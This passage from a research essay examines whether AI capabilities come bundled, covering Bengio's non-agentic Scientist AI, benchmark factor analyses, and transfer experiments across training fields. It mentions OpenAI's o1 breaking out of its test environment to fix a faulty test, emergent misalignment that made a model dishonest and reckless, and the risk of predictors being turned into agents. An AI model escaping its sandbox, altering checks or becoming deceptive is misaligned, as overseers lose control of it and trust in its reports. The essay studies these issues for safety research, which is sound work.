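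The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data in terms of causes and effects. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is true. It does not commit to the single best theory. It averages the predictions of all of them, weighting each according to Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

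If two theories fit the data equally well and one takes ten more bits to write down, the longer theory gets about a thousandth of the weight of the shorter one. If they are equally long and only one implies that an action is dangerous, that theory still gets half the weight, whereas ordinary training might arrive at the reassuring theory by chance.

Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. The methods that Bengio and colleagues wanted to use for this had worked only on short theories about particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

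The training data would also need rewriting. A language model trained on "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such things. The Scientist AI's data would record that a certain person made the claim on a certain date, and the system would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Learning to explain what people write, instead of continuing it as they would, is supposed to keep the system from picking up human goals such as self-preservation.

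In July 2026, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio leads as scientific director, published a more formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The paper, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, adds the requirement that training never reward the predictor for what happens in the world after it answers. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. It may predict the consequences of its own answers, but no one may use those consequences to adjust it or to choose between versions of it.

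The paper then proves that training has a probability of at most *C* × *R* of producing a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would lead to serious harm even with a safety filter in place. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training error, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

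Those numbers are illustrative, and the safety case depends on the real ones being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, which a predictor is very unlikely to give by chance. They argue that *C* is modest because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. Both claims are reasonable, but neither follows from the mathematics, so they would need testing on an actual system.

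The Scientist AI is still only an argument that high skill is possible without agency, since no such system seems to exist yet. The 2026 paper states what the rewriting of the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), Patriquin described LawZero's leaders as hoping to create a safe model. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In late November, LawZero's research page listed papers but no released model. One of the papers reports experiments, but these were on existing language models, which could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity.

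It also leaves Branwen's point about learning unsettled. Bengio and colleagues explain AlphaGo's success differently, arguing that it became superhuman because the rules of Go let it generate unlimited games to learn from. A system with a good world model could likewise practise on imagined cases without acting on the real world. But the rules of Go fit on a page, and the researchers concede in their 2025 paper that this approach has generally done worse where a system must first learn the rules.

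The 2026 paper allows the predictor to look things up or run code to improve an answer, and lets new observations enter the data for a later training run. It rules out training the predictor on the effects of its own actions, the way many of today's models learn to program. Nobody knows how much less skilled that restriction would make the predictor.

### Putting a predictor in a loop

A system with no goals of its own can still be used to pursue someone else's. A user could ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve some aim, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program could ask the questions and carry out the answers instead. The combination would pursue a goal over many steps and adjust its actions along the way, which is all that agency requires. The 2025 paper describes this possibility and warns that a user could create such an agent by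 accident.

A planning tool might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan that its owner's resources allow. The tool is one of the most useful of those resources, so the best plan may well involve using it as an agent.

Despite this objection, the proposal has two advantages for anyone worried about losing control of AI. A person sets the loop's goal, and others can inspect it in the code, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning might acquire a goal that nobody chose or noticed. Bengio and colleagues would also have a copy of the predictor estimate the harm from each proposed action and block the action if the risk were too high.

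Non-agentic designs do little to prevent misuse. The 2025 paper acknowledges that people could use a Scientist AI to design biological weapons or tailor propaganda. A predictor that can identify which experiments would yield a medicine can often identify which would yield a poison, and a filter that blocks questions about poisons only withholds that knowledge. Therefore, even a design that completely separated intelligence from built-in goals would not separate useful capabilities from hazardous ones.

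### Agency that customers pay for

Branwen also argues, independently of any theory of learning, that companies have commercial reasons to let AIs act on their own. People want a task done, and good advice on how to do it is only a substitute. Keeping a person in charge of each step also limits speed. If human approval takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process, so the better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the human. The human may eventually make the results worse. In chess played by teams of people and computers, the human partner once added a great deal, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

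Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand decisions to AI where speed matters, as in markets and on battlefields. He thinks the pressure is much weaker for strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and people have more time to evaluate an AI's advice before taking it. That seems right for a general choosing a war plan, but it is less reassuring about hazardous skills such as hacking, which consists mostly of fast, small steps.

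On the same companion site, *Aren't AIs just tools?* claims that AI companies are trying to make their models agentic because users want it. It also claims that AIs tend to become more driven as they are trained to be more effective, whatever their makers intend, and gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. If only the first claim is true, a company could stop adding agency, and laws or treaties that favoured tools could make that commercially viable. If the second is also true, the company would have to give up some skill as well. The o1 example is consistent with either possibility, because OpenAI had trained the model to solve hard problems and the test gave it the means to act.

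Even researchers who would rather avoid agents face demand for them. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says that its safety case does not cover agents built on top of the predictor, and that its researchers are now working on such extensions.

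## What test scores across many models show

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, and developers and outside groups have published enough scores to measure how strong this pattern is. The scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems marked in a fixed way, in subjects from graduate-level science to programming and office work.

### Reducing many scores to one number

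Principal component analysis summarises a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst first rescales each column so that its average is zero and its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is one. Each component is a weighted sum of a model's rescaled scores. The squares of the weights must sum to one, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variance. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across models. The second varies most among the weighted sums that don't correlate with the first, and so on.

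When the first component accounts for much of the variance and its weights are all positive and similar, it is close to a plain average of the test scores, and researchers call it a general factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904, after observing that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

The mathematics is simple if every pair of tests has the same positive correlation *r* (0 means that two tests are unrelated, 1 that they agree perfectly). Each of the *K* rescaled tests has a variance of 1, so the total variance is *K*. Since the tests are interchangeable, the first component gives them all the same weight, 1/√*K*. The plain sum of the tests has a variance of *K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*r*, and the weights divide this by *K*, leaving 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*. The first component's share of the total is therefore:

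(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.875, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.875)/5, or 90%, of the variance in scores. If the correlations differ, using their average in this formula gives the minimum share the first component could explain.

Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because the share of variance the first component explains depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the share is 60% with five tests and 51% with fifty. Even five unrelated tests give 20%, and more if there are only a few models, because their scores on different tests will then correlate by chance. Careful studies therefore use parallel analysis, which compares each component with those from tables of random data of the same size and keeps only the ones that are clearly larger. Many also use factor analysis,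 a related method that describes only the variance the tests share.

### How strongly scores go together

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) examined 591 models on 12 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the general factor in that study accounted for about 66% of the variance. The usual figure for human tests is 40–60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten tests. Even the test least correlated with that factor, a collection of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, had a correlation of 0.77.

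The general factor remains large among 2026 models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed July results from a public leaderboard for 96 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) with complete scores on twelve tests. The first component explained 79% of the variance in scores, and parallel analysis did not support a second.

Epoch AI got a lower figure, about half, from a broader but less complete collection of tests made since 2023, for which it had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. The main weights were all positive and fairly even. In a separate comparison of 17 tests, it found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. These correlations compare how tests rank the models, and some are based on only five models. Still, a model's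 rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this agreement between tests to place models on a single scale, using results from 41 tests. When the same models have taken two tests, their scores show which test is harder, and a model gets a higher index for doing well on harder tests. Models from different years can therefore be compared even if they took different tests. A model's index predicts its scores on individual tests well, which is evidence that a single dimension underlies them. The existence of the index isn't evidence of this, because it assumes a single dimension.

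Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 tests, covering less than a quarter of the possible model-test pairs. They hid some of these scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points out of 100, using two factors plus an average level for each model and test. Five well-chosen tests were enough to estimate the rest of a model's scores to within about four points.

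The paper also reports that two components explain over 90% of the variance in the parts of the table with no missing scores, but those parts are small. The one with ten tests has only seven models. Seven models can differ from their average in at most six independent ways, so two components would explain a good deal of the variance even in random data. The successful predictions are therefore more convincing evidence than the 90% figure.

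Some studies find more than one factor. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 tests. Zhu points out that the number depends on the rule for keeping factors as well as on the data. *From Benchmarks to Skills* kept any factor that accounted for more variance than a single test, which is a looser rule than parallel analysis. The number of factors is therefore a poor guide to how many abilities the models have.

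### Why the same scores fit different explanations

Correlations between test scores cannot settle whether capabilities have to advance together or only happen to. Suppose, for example, that every model has one underlying ability, and its score on each test is this ability plus an error specific to that test. If the ability accounts for 87.5% of the variance on each of five tests, every pair of tests correlates at 0.875, and the first principal component explains 90% of the total variance.

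Now suppose there is no such ability. Each test requires its own skill, and training on one skill does not improve the others. Some developers have far bigger budgets than others, but each divides its budget evenly among the five skills. If budget differences account for 87.5% of the variance on each test, the correlations are again 0.875 and the first component again explains 90%.

The two tables of scores would look the same. We could tell the two cases apart only if a developer spent its whole budget on one skill. Its other scores would rise in the first case and stay the same in the second. Hardly any leading developer trains a general model this way.

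Psychologists have argued for a century over a similar question, whether people have one general mental ability or many separate ones. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested an answer between the two: mental tests correlate because each draws on many small, independent abilities, and the selections overlap. If each test uses a random 80% of a large pool of abilities, two tests will have 64% of the pool in common. Their correlation is the shared part divided by the part each test uses, 0.64/0.80, or 0.8. Test scores can therefore show a large general factor even if there is no general ability, and AI models' scores could show one in the same way if the skills tested share prerequisites.

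### Removing the effect of size and date

AI models are a worse sample for this kind of analysis than people are. As Krakauer notes, each model is an attempt to improve on earlier ones, most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers work towards known tests. These factors could make test scores correlate even without any shared ability.

When a comparison covers models released many years apart, any two skills that improved over that period will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Epoch AI gives the example of a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, with results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in nearly the same order on almost any test.

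Several researchers have tried to subtract these trends. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), using 19 tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. He fitted a curve predicting each task's scores from the number of parameters, then correlated what was left over. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula, that would reduce the first component's minimum share from about two thirds to about half.

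Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. In his standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. His own statistical model included size and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and S-shaped progress. In that model, two factors explained 41% and 36%. But rescaling the scores without including size gave nearly the same result, 41% and 37%. The split therefore came from the rescaling and is weak evidence about the role of size.

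Adjusting for release date has a similar effect. Krakauer found that it lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77% for 19 models on five tests. In Zhu's analysis, which extracted three factors, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the data are consistent with anything from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. In both studies, a model that was unusually good for its date on one test still tended to be unusually good on the others.

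The correlation that remains after adjusting for model size and date could understate or overstate how deeply capabilities are bundled. It could be too low because, if larger training runs improve one underlying ability, adjusting for size removes the shared improvement that the correlation is meant to measure. It could be too high because models of the same size and date can still differ in the quality of their data and in how much their makers spent on them.

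### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer reports that the general factor has been weakening. On four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. If this were right, capabilities would be getting easier to separate.

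However, the three periods contain only eight, seven and four models. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to test for a second factor, and they are also too few to establish a decline. When he randomly shuffled the scores of the eight earlier models, the first component still explained at least 61% of the variance one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce even larger shares, so the 64% is of almost no use.

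A better comparison, using five tests and seven models in each of the first two periods, shows the first component's share falling from about 92% to 77%. Some fall is expected, though, because the differences between models shrink as they approach full marks on a test. Errors then make up more of the remaining differences, so correlations drop even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before. When Krakauer added the models one after another to a single pool, the first component's share on the four tests never fell below 90%.

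The formula allows a rough comparison of these results with newer ones. A share of 92% on four tests corresponds to a uniform correlation of about 0.89, and 64% to 0.52. Zhu's 79% on twelve tests in 2026 corresponds to about 0.78. Because the tests and the range of models differ, the comparison does not rule out a decline, but the general factor clearly did not collapse when reasoning models arrived.

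Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between skills. After he removed the first component from the five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this to mean that gains in one skill come at the expense of another, but most of the pattern follows from the arithmetic. The first component was nearly a plain average, and subtracting a model's average from its scores leaves remainders that must add up to about zero. For five tests with equal remaining variance, the average correlation has to be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not any trade-off exists.

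Scores on competition mathematics still correlated with those on graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming problems. This suggests that some skills group together beyond the general factor, though the evidence again comes from only 19 models.

### Where models are uneven

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis reflects the strength of Anthropic's models at agentic work, which Epoch AI took as slight evidence for contingent bundling. Its largest positive weights are on tests of office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and its largest negative weights are on tests of vision and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's. But the component was barely larger than chance would produce, and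 it describes models from 2025 and earlier.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second component, but in theirs competition mathematics falls on the same side as agentic web search, while coding and long-document tasks fall on the other. A fixed division between agentic and mathematical ability should have produced the same split in both studies. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work relating the second factor to how much a model has trained on the kind of task in a test, which would favour the contingent view. The age of the tests may also affect the split, since several at the mathematical end date from 2026 while the coding end includes older ones.

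Post-training appears to change some skills independently of others. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the individual answers of more than 4,000 open models on six tests, and separated a general factor from what was specific to each test. The general factor rose steadily with model size, but the part specific to following instructions did not. It depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model.

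Instruction-tuned models also tended to score lower on the component specific to a test of informal reasoning, though this association was much less reliable. Many of the 4,000 models are modified versions of a few base models, so the sample contains far fewer independent cases. The same is true of Kearns's sample, which comes from the same leaderboard.

Epoch AI also suggests checking whether scores on an unusual test, one that developers have not trained for, correlate with scores on other tests. Haznitrama and colleagues tried something close to this with visual puzzles in which the model must complete a pattern. Across ten models, puzzle scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with average scores on standard tests, though with so few models the true correlation could easily be as high as 0.6. When they combined their three kinds of puzzle, in both text and pictures, the correlation with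 the standard tests was 0.86.

Creativity may also be partly separate. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six creative fields, and that this factor persisted after controlling for abstract reasoning. Creative skill is therefore less likely to be just reasoning, but it could still depend on other parts of the general factor.

### Agentic and hazardous skills

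Models' scores on agentic tests correlate closely with their scores on other tests. Four of the twelve tests in Zhu's study cover paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps, and these four did not form a separate factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four tests grouped on one of them, but the factors correlated with one another at around 0.7.

Zhu also predicted each of the four agentic tests from the other eleven tests. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and using three factors raised this to 81%. Information beyond general ability therefore improved predictions a little with the best-fitting methods, though not with others. Because the eleven tests always included the other three agentic ones, Zhu did not establish how well purely academic tests would predict agency.

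There is less evidence on hazardous skills. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 133 tests include CyberGym, in which models try to trigger known flaws in real software. CyberGym has a positive weight on the general factor, like every other test in the set. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that a single component explained 95% of the variance across 23 cybersecurity tasks. That result comes from only ten models and doesn't show how hacking tasks relate to ordinary programming.

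For forecasting hazards, it may not matter much whether the correlations come from an inherent link between capabilities or just from developers' choices. As long as developers keep improving everything together, a model's general score will be a fair guide to its hacking skill. But almost none of the models in these tables come from a developer that had deliberately tried to limit hacking skill, so the score could stop being a fair guide as soon as one does.

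## Experiments on whether training in one field improves others

Researchers can test how deep bundling goes by training a model on one field, such as mathematics, and measuring how its other skills change. If bundling is deep, those skills should improve too. Unlike the parity experiment, these studies use real fields and real language models, though most of the models are small.

### Code in pretraining

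Developers have long suspected that training on code improves a model's general reasoning. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Code, or Not to Code?* by pretraining 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In the cleanest comparison, six of the smaller models were each trained on 200 billion tokens, with only the share of code varying. Compared with training on no code, scores on tests of reasoning in ordinary language were 3.4% higher (in relative terms) with 25% code and 18.3% lower with only code. Scores for world knowledge fell as code replaced text, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%.

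A better training method began with equal parts code and text and then continued on mostly text. It improved reasoning by 8.2% over a model trained only on text. These effects are modest compared with the effect on programming, where the model trained without code scored zero.

Newer work suggests that training on programs may not itself improve mathematical reasoning. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that earlier studies counted web markup and other mixtures of code and prose as code. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and removed the standalone programs but kept documents that mix code with explanation. The model trained with the programs scored 14.38% lower on mathematics tests than the one trained without them. It did about as well on school word problems, but 22.64% worse on a harder test called MATH.

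The team trained both models on the same amount of text, so when it removed the programs from one model's training, it added more of everything else, including mathematics. The result may only show that mathematics is better practice for mathematics than programs are, and doesn't mean that learning to program damages mathematical ability. It still counts against the idea that code is a powerful general exercise in reasoning, because such an exercise should have helped more than the text it displaced.

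When the team removed the mathematics data instead, the effects differed between programming tests. Including mathematics data raised scores on CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, by 37.11%, but lowered scores on CruxEval, a test of understanding what short programs do, by 17.30%. The team also replaced part of the mathematics data with more clearly structured material, without changing the total amount. Mathematics scores rose by 17.56% and programming scores fell by about 1%, so in this one experiment the change came close to improving mathematics alone.

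### From mathematics to other subjects

Post-training experiments are cheaper, so there are many more of them. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the base model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer, and another to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. The table gives their scores in per cent.

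| Test | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After training on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
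| Recognising invented claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

A simple way to measure bundling is to divide the average gain on other tests by the average gain in the field the model trained on:

ratio = off-target gain / on-target gain

A ratio of 1 means that, on average, other skills improved as much as the trained one, 0 means they did not change, and a negative ratio means they got worse. With reinforcement learning, the model gained 26.2 points in mathematics and an average of 20.8 points in the other four fields: 15.1 in science, 10.9 in programming, 54.7 in planning and 2.6 in medicine. The ratio is 20.8/26.2, or about 0.8, which looks like very strong bundling.

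Most of that comes from the planning test, and the base model's score of 10.7 on it is suspicious. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3 for the same base model on the same test. Most likely, the model in the earlier study often failed to give its answers in the expected form, and training on mathematics fixed this. Without the planning test, the average off-target gain is 9.5 points and the ratio falls to 0.36. On the remaining three tests, the copy trained on examples has a ratio of only 0.04, because its large gain in science barely outweighs its losses in programming and medicine.

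Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with the same mathematics data, which allows a check on the figure. Their Qwen model had a ratio of about 0.32 on the same three tests, with one different mathematics test. This is close to the earlier result even though the model improved much less in mathematics. They also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same data. It gained only about 2 points in mathematics and lost nearly 1 point on average in the other three subjects. The ratio means little when the mathematics gain is so small, but the amount of transfer clearly depends on the model as well as the subject. Gemma had already been post-trained, so it may have had less to gain from further post-training.

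### Forgetting

Training on examples makes models forget more than reinforcement learning does. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, the copy trained on examples lost 27 points on following instructions, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning lost nothing. They found the same difference among more than 20 open models that other developers had trained to reason. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma on examples, its score fell on every test outside mathematics, including from 30.5 to 8.9 on LiveCodeBench.

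In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it stays close to how it already writes, while training on examples moves it towards the writing in those examples. Huan and colleagues used KL divergence, a standard measure, to compare how far each method had moved the models' word choices from those of the base model. On instruction-following prompts, which were unrelated to the training, the divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after training on examples without long deliberation. The worked solutions used as examples came from another Qwen model, which may be why Gemma forgot more than Qwen did.

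Some of this forgetting is probably superficial. After training on examples, both of Cheng, Huang and colleagues' models scored 0.0 on a science test that allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens. A model that had lost its knowledge of science would still get some questions right by luck, so a score of zero suggests that the models' reasoning exceeded the limit or their answers were in the wrong form. Developers therefore can't count on a model forgetting a hazardous skill while it learns something else.

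Reinforcement learning in one field can also worsen performance in others. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, science, code, following instructions and agentic office tasks. Training the smaller model to follow instructions cut its score on a test of agentic tool use by 9.8 points, and the drop grew as training continued.

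Training on harder problems in one field can also do more harm to performance in others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained only on harder mathematics problems with one trained on problems of all levels. The first model scored 5.9 points higher on a mathematics competition but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a test of fairly easy programming.

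### Teaching skills or drawing them out

When training on mathematics improves a model's answers in science, the model might have learned something in mathematics that also works in science. Or it might have already learned the science in pretraining, and any practice at answering carefully would have helped it use that knowledge.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a pattern that fits the second explanation. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six fields, then tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose readily whichever field the model was trained on. Scores in logic puzzles, predicting what programs do and reading tables rose much less unless the model was trained on that field. The first three fields are common in pretraining data and the other three are rarer, so the researchers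 suggest that reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing skills in the first group and teaches new ones in the second.

In other experiments too, training in one field did little to improve models in an unfamiliar one. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on logic problems raised a model's score on a logic test to about 97%, while training on mathematics or science mostly left it near 30%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all six fields, and it scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house. Two models of the same size that other groups had trained on mathematics scored 1% or less.

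In familiar fields, what the model practises seems to matter little. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model rating the answers, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also cite research in which random or deliberately wrong rewards improved the reasoning of Qwen models. A model can't have learned mathematics from random rewards, so it must already have had the ability.

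Researchers test this more directly by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting how many problems it solves at least once. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried this on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. With one attempt per problem, training raised their Qwen model's score from 15.7% to 33.5%. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model solved 90.0% of the problems and the trained one 83.3%. Training made good solutions more likely without widening the range of problems the model could solve.

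However, the same mathematics training raised the share of BoxNet puzzles solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The base model rarely solved these puzzles. This is a better example of transfer than most of the headline gains, because giving the base model more attempts did not close the gap.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical model that explains both transfer and forgetting. It assumes that an AI model first chooses a strategy and then answers, and that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often it chooses each strategy. In the limiting case, only the strategies that the training problems favour most remain, and their frequencies relative to each other are the same as before training.

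Mathematics training could change a model's success rate at programming without teaching it anything about programming. Suppose a model tries exhaustive search on half of its attempts at a programming problem, a formula on 30% and binary search on 20%, and only binary search works. It succeeds 20% of the time. If mathematics training eliminates the formula and keeps the other two methods in the same proportion, the success rate rises to 20/(50 + 20), or about 29%. If the training eliminates binary search instead, the success rate drops to zero.

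The team found some support for this when they compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers, though a larger sample might have included some of those strategies.

If post-training mostly draws out existing skills, these experiments are weaker evidence about how capabilities form than their scores suggest, because models had already learned many of the skills together in pretraining. That would make it harder for developers to keep a hazardous skill weak just by leaving it out of post-training. If the skill is as common in the pretraining data as ordinary programming, practice in other fields may bring it out, which would fit with Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 5 improved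 at cyber tasks it had not trained on. Leaving the skill out should work much better if it is as unfamiliar as zebra puzzles. These are predictions from results in other subjects, since the experiments did not measure hacking or weapons skills.

### From one kind of task to agency

It is harder to tell whether practice in mathematics or code makes a model more agentic, partly because many tests of planning involve no action. In experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, mathematics training raised a Qwen model's score on ACPBench, a set of questions about plans, from 54.3 to 66.1, and adding 5,000 coding problems raised it to 72.1. But the same mathematics training lowered Gemma's score from 69.3 to 65.0. On a test of using software tools, Qwen instead fell from 30.9 to 22.7 and Gemma rose from 43.3 to 52.6, so these results show no general gain in agency.

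Wu and colleagues found that agentic tool use was almost independent of the other fields. Training their 4-billion-parameter model on office tasks raised its tool-use score from 63.9 to 72.2 but changed its mathematics, science and code scores by no more than 2 points. However, training in mathematics improved performance in science, and vice versa. Training on mathematics raised science scores by about 5 points, nearly as much as training on science did.

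The changes inside the networks followed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues compared the directions in which training in each field moved a model's parameters, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In one middle layer, mathematics and science scored 0.022 in the smaller model and 0.051 in the larger, while every pair involving agentic tasks or instruction following scored within 0.0023 of zero. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that training on mathematics and training on code moved small Qwen models in slightly opposed directions, whereas Wu and colleagues found them slightly aligned. Because even the larger figures are tiny and the findings conflict, the test scores are probably a better guide to whether training in one field improves another.

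At this scale, developers can apparently improve tool use without improving academic skills. But these office tasks are simple compared with the work that leading agents do.

Training on demanding agentic tasks carries over more widely, at least to other agentic work. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, by reinforcement learning on only 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of them the model had to change an existing program without breaking it, and in the other 700 it had to produce something by typing commands. Its scores rose on all six outside tests the team ran. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing software, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, it rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects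 can take an agent up to ten hours, the model completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1, though none of its training tasks was nearly that long.

Mehta and colleagues then compared the two models' work on tasks that only the trained one had completed. The untrained model usually knew enough about the subject, but it forgot a requirement, tested too little, broke something that had worked or relied on an assumption it hadn't checked. The trained model avoided these mistakes. The researchers conclude that the model carried over "a way of finishing work" rather than knowledge of any field. In earlier experiments by the same group, training on office work that included no software engineering raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, from 20.5% to 26.3%.

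These results come from single runs by researchers at Surge AI, which built the training tasks. All six tests involve coding or command-line work, and the researchers did not measure whether the model got worse at anything else. Still, habits like checking one's work and remembering all the requirements are useful in almost any long task, including an attack on a computer system. Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes some security tasks. If agentic training teaches these habits, developers will find it hard to limit the benefit to the tasks they intended.

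Agentic practice transfers poorly when tasks reward different habits. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one visual game at a time and tested them on four. Several kinds of training improved performance on one of the games, but otherwise models gained mainly on the game they had practised. Practising FrozenLake, for example, made a model worse at 2048. The paper attributes the worst losses in its experiments to the way training can teach a default strategy that works in one setting but is wrong in another.

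### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced it by training the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers to general questions rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

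This is a change in what the model tends to do rather than in what it can do. A model doesn't need a new skill to give reckless advice, and it can stop being honest without losing the ability to tell the truth. The same experiment supports this distinction. The researchers took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the misaligned one while it was answering. Without any retraining, its honesty score rose to 79.4%, well above where it had started, and the share of misaligned answers fell to 24.2%. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, but not that capabilities are bundled.

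Such effects may be difficult to avoid. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset, looking for a model that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They did not find a strong example. Training also shifted the model's internal activity in overlapping ways on the training prompts and on unrelated questions. However, the misalignment was much greater on some questions than on others.

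Behaviour can also change when the training data contains nothing bad. After Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained their Qwen model on mathematics, its score fell from 74.0 to 66.3 on one test of refusing harmful requests and from 29.4 to 21.0 on another. A model that refuses less often is more useful to a criminal even if its skills haven't changed. A developer who makes a specialised model by training a general one further should therefore test both its behaviour and its abilities far outside its speciality.

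## Experiments that leave out or remove hazardous knowledge

The experiments in the last section added training in one field and measured what else changed. Other experiments leave out or remove a model's knowledge of one subject and test whether its other abilities survive. Developers can do this before pretraining by filtering the data, during pretraining by confining knowledge of the subject to parts of the network that they can delete, or after the model is finished by unlearning or pruning.

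### Filtering the data

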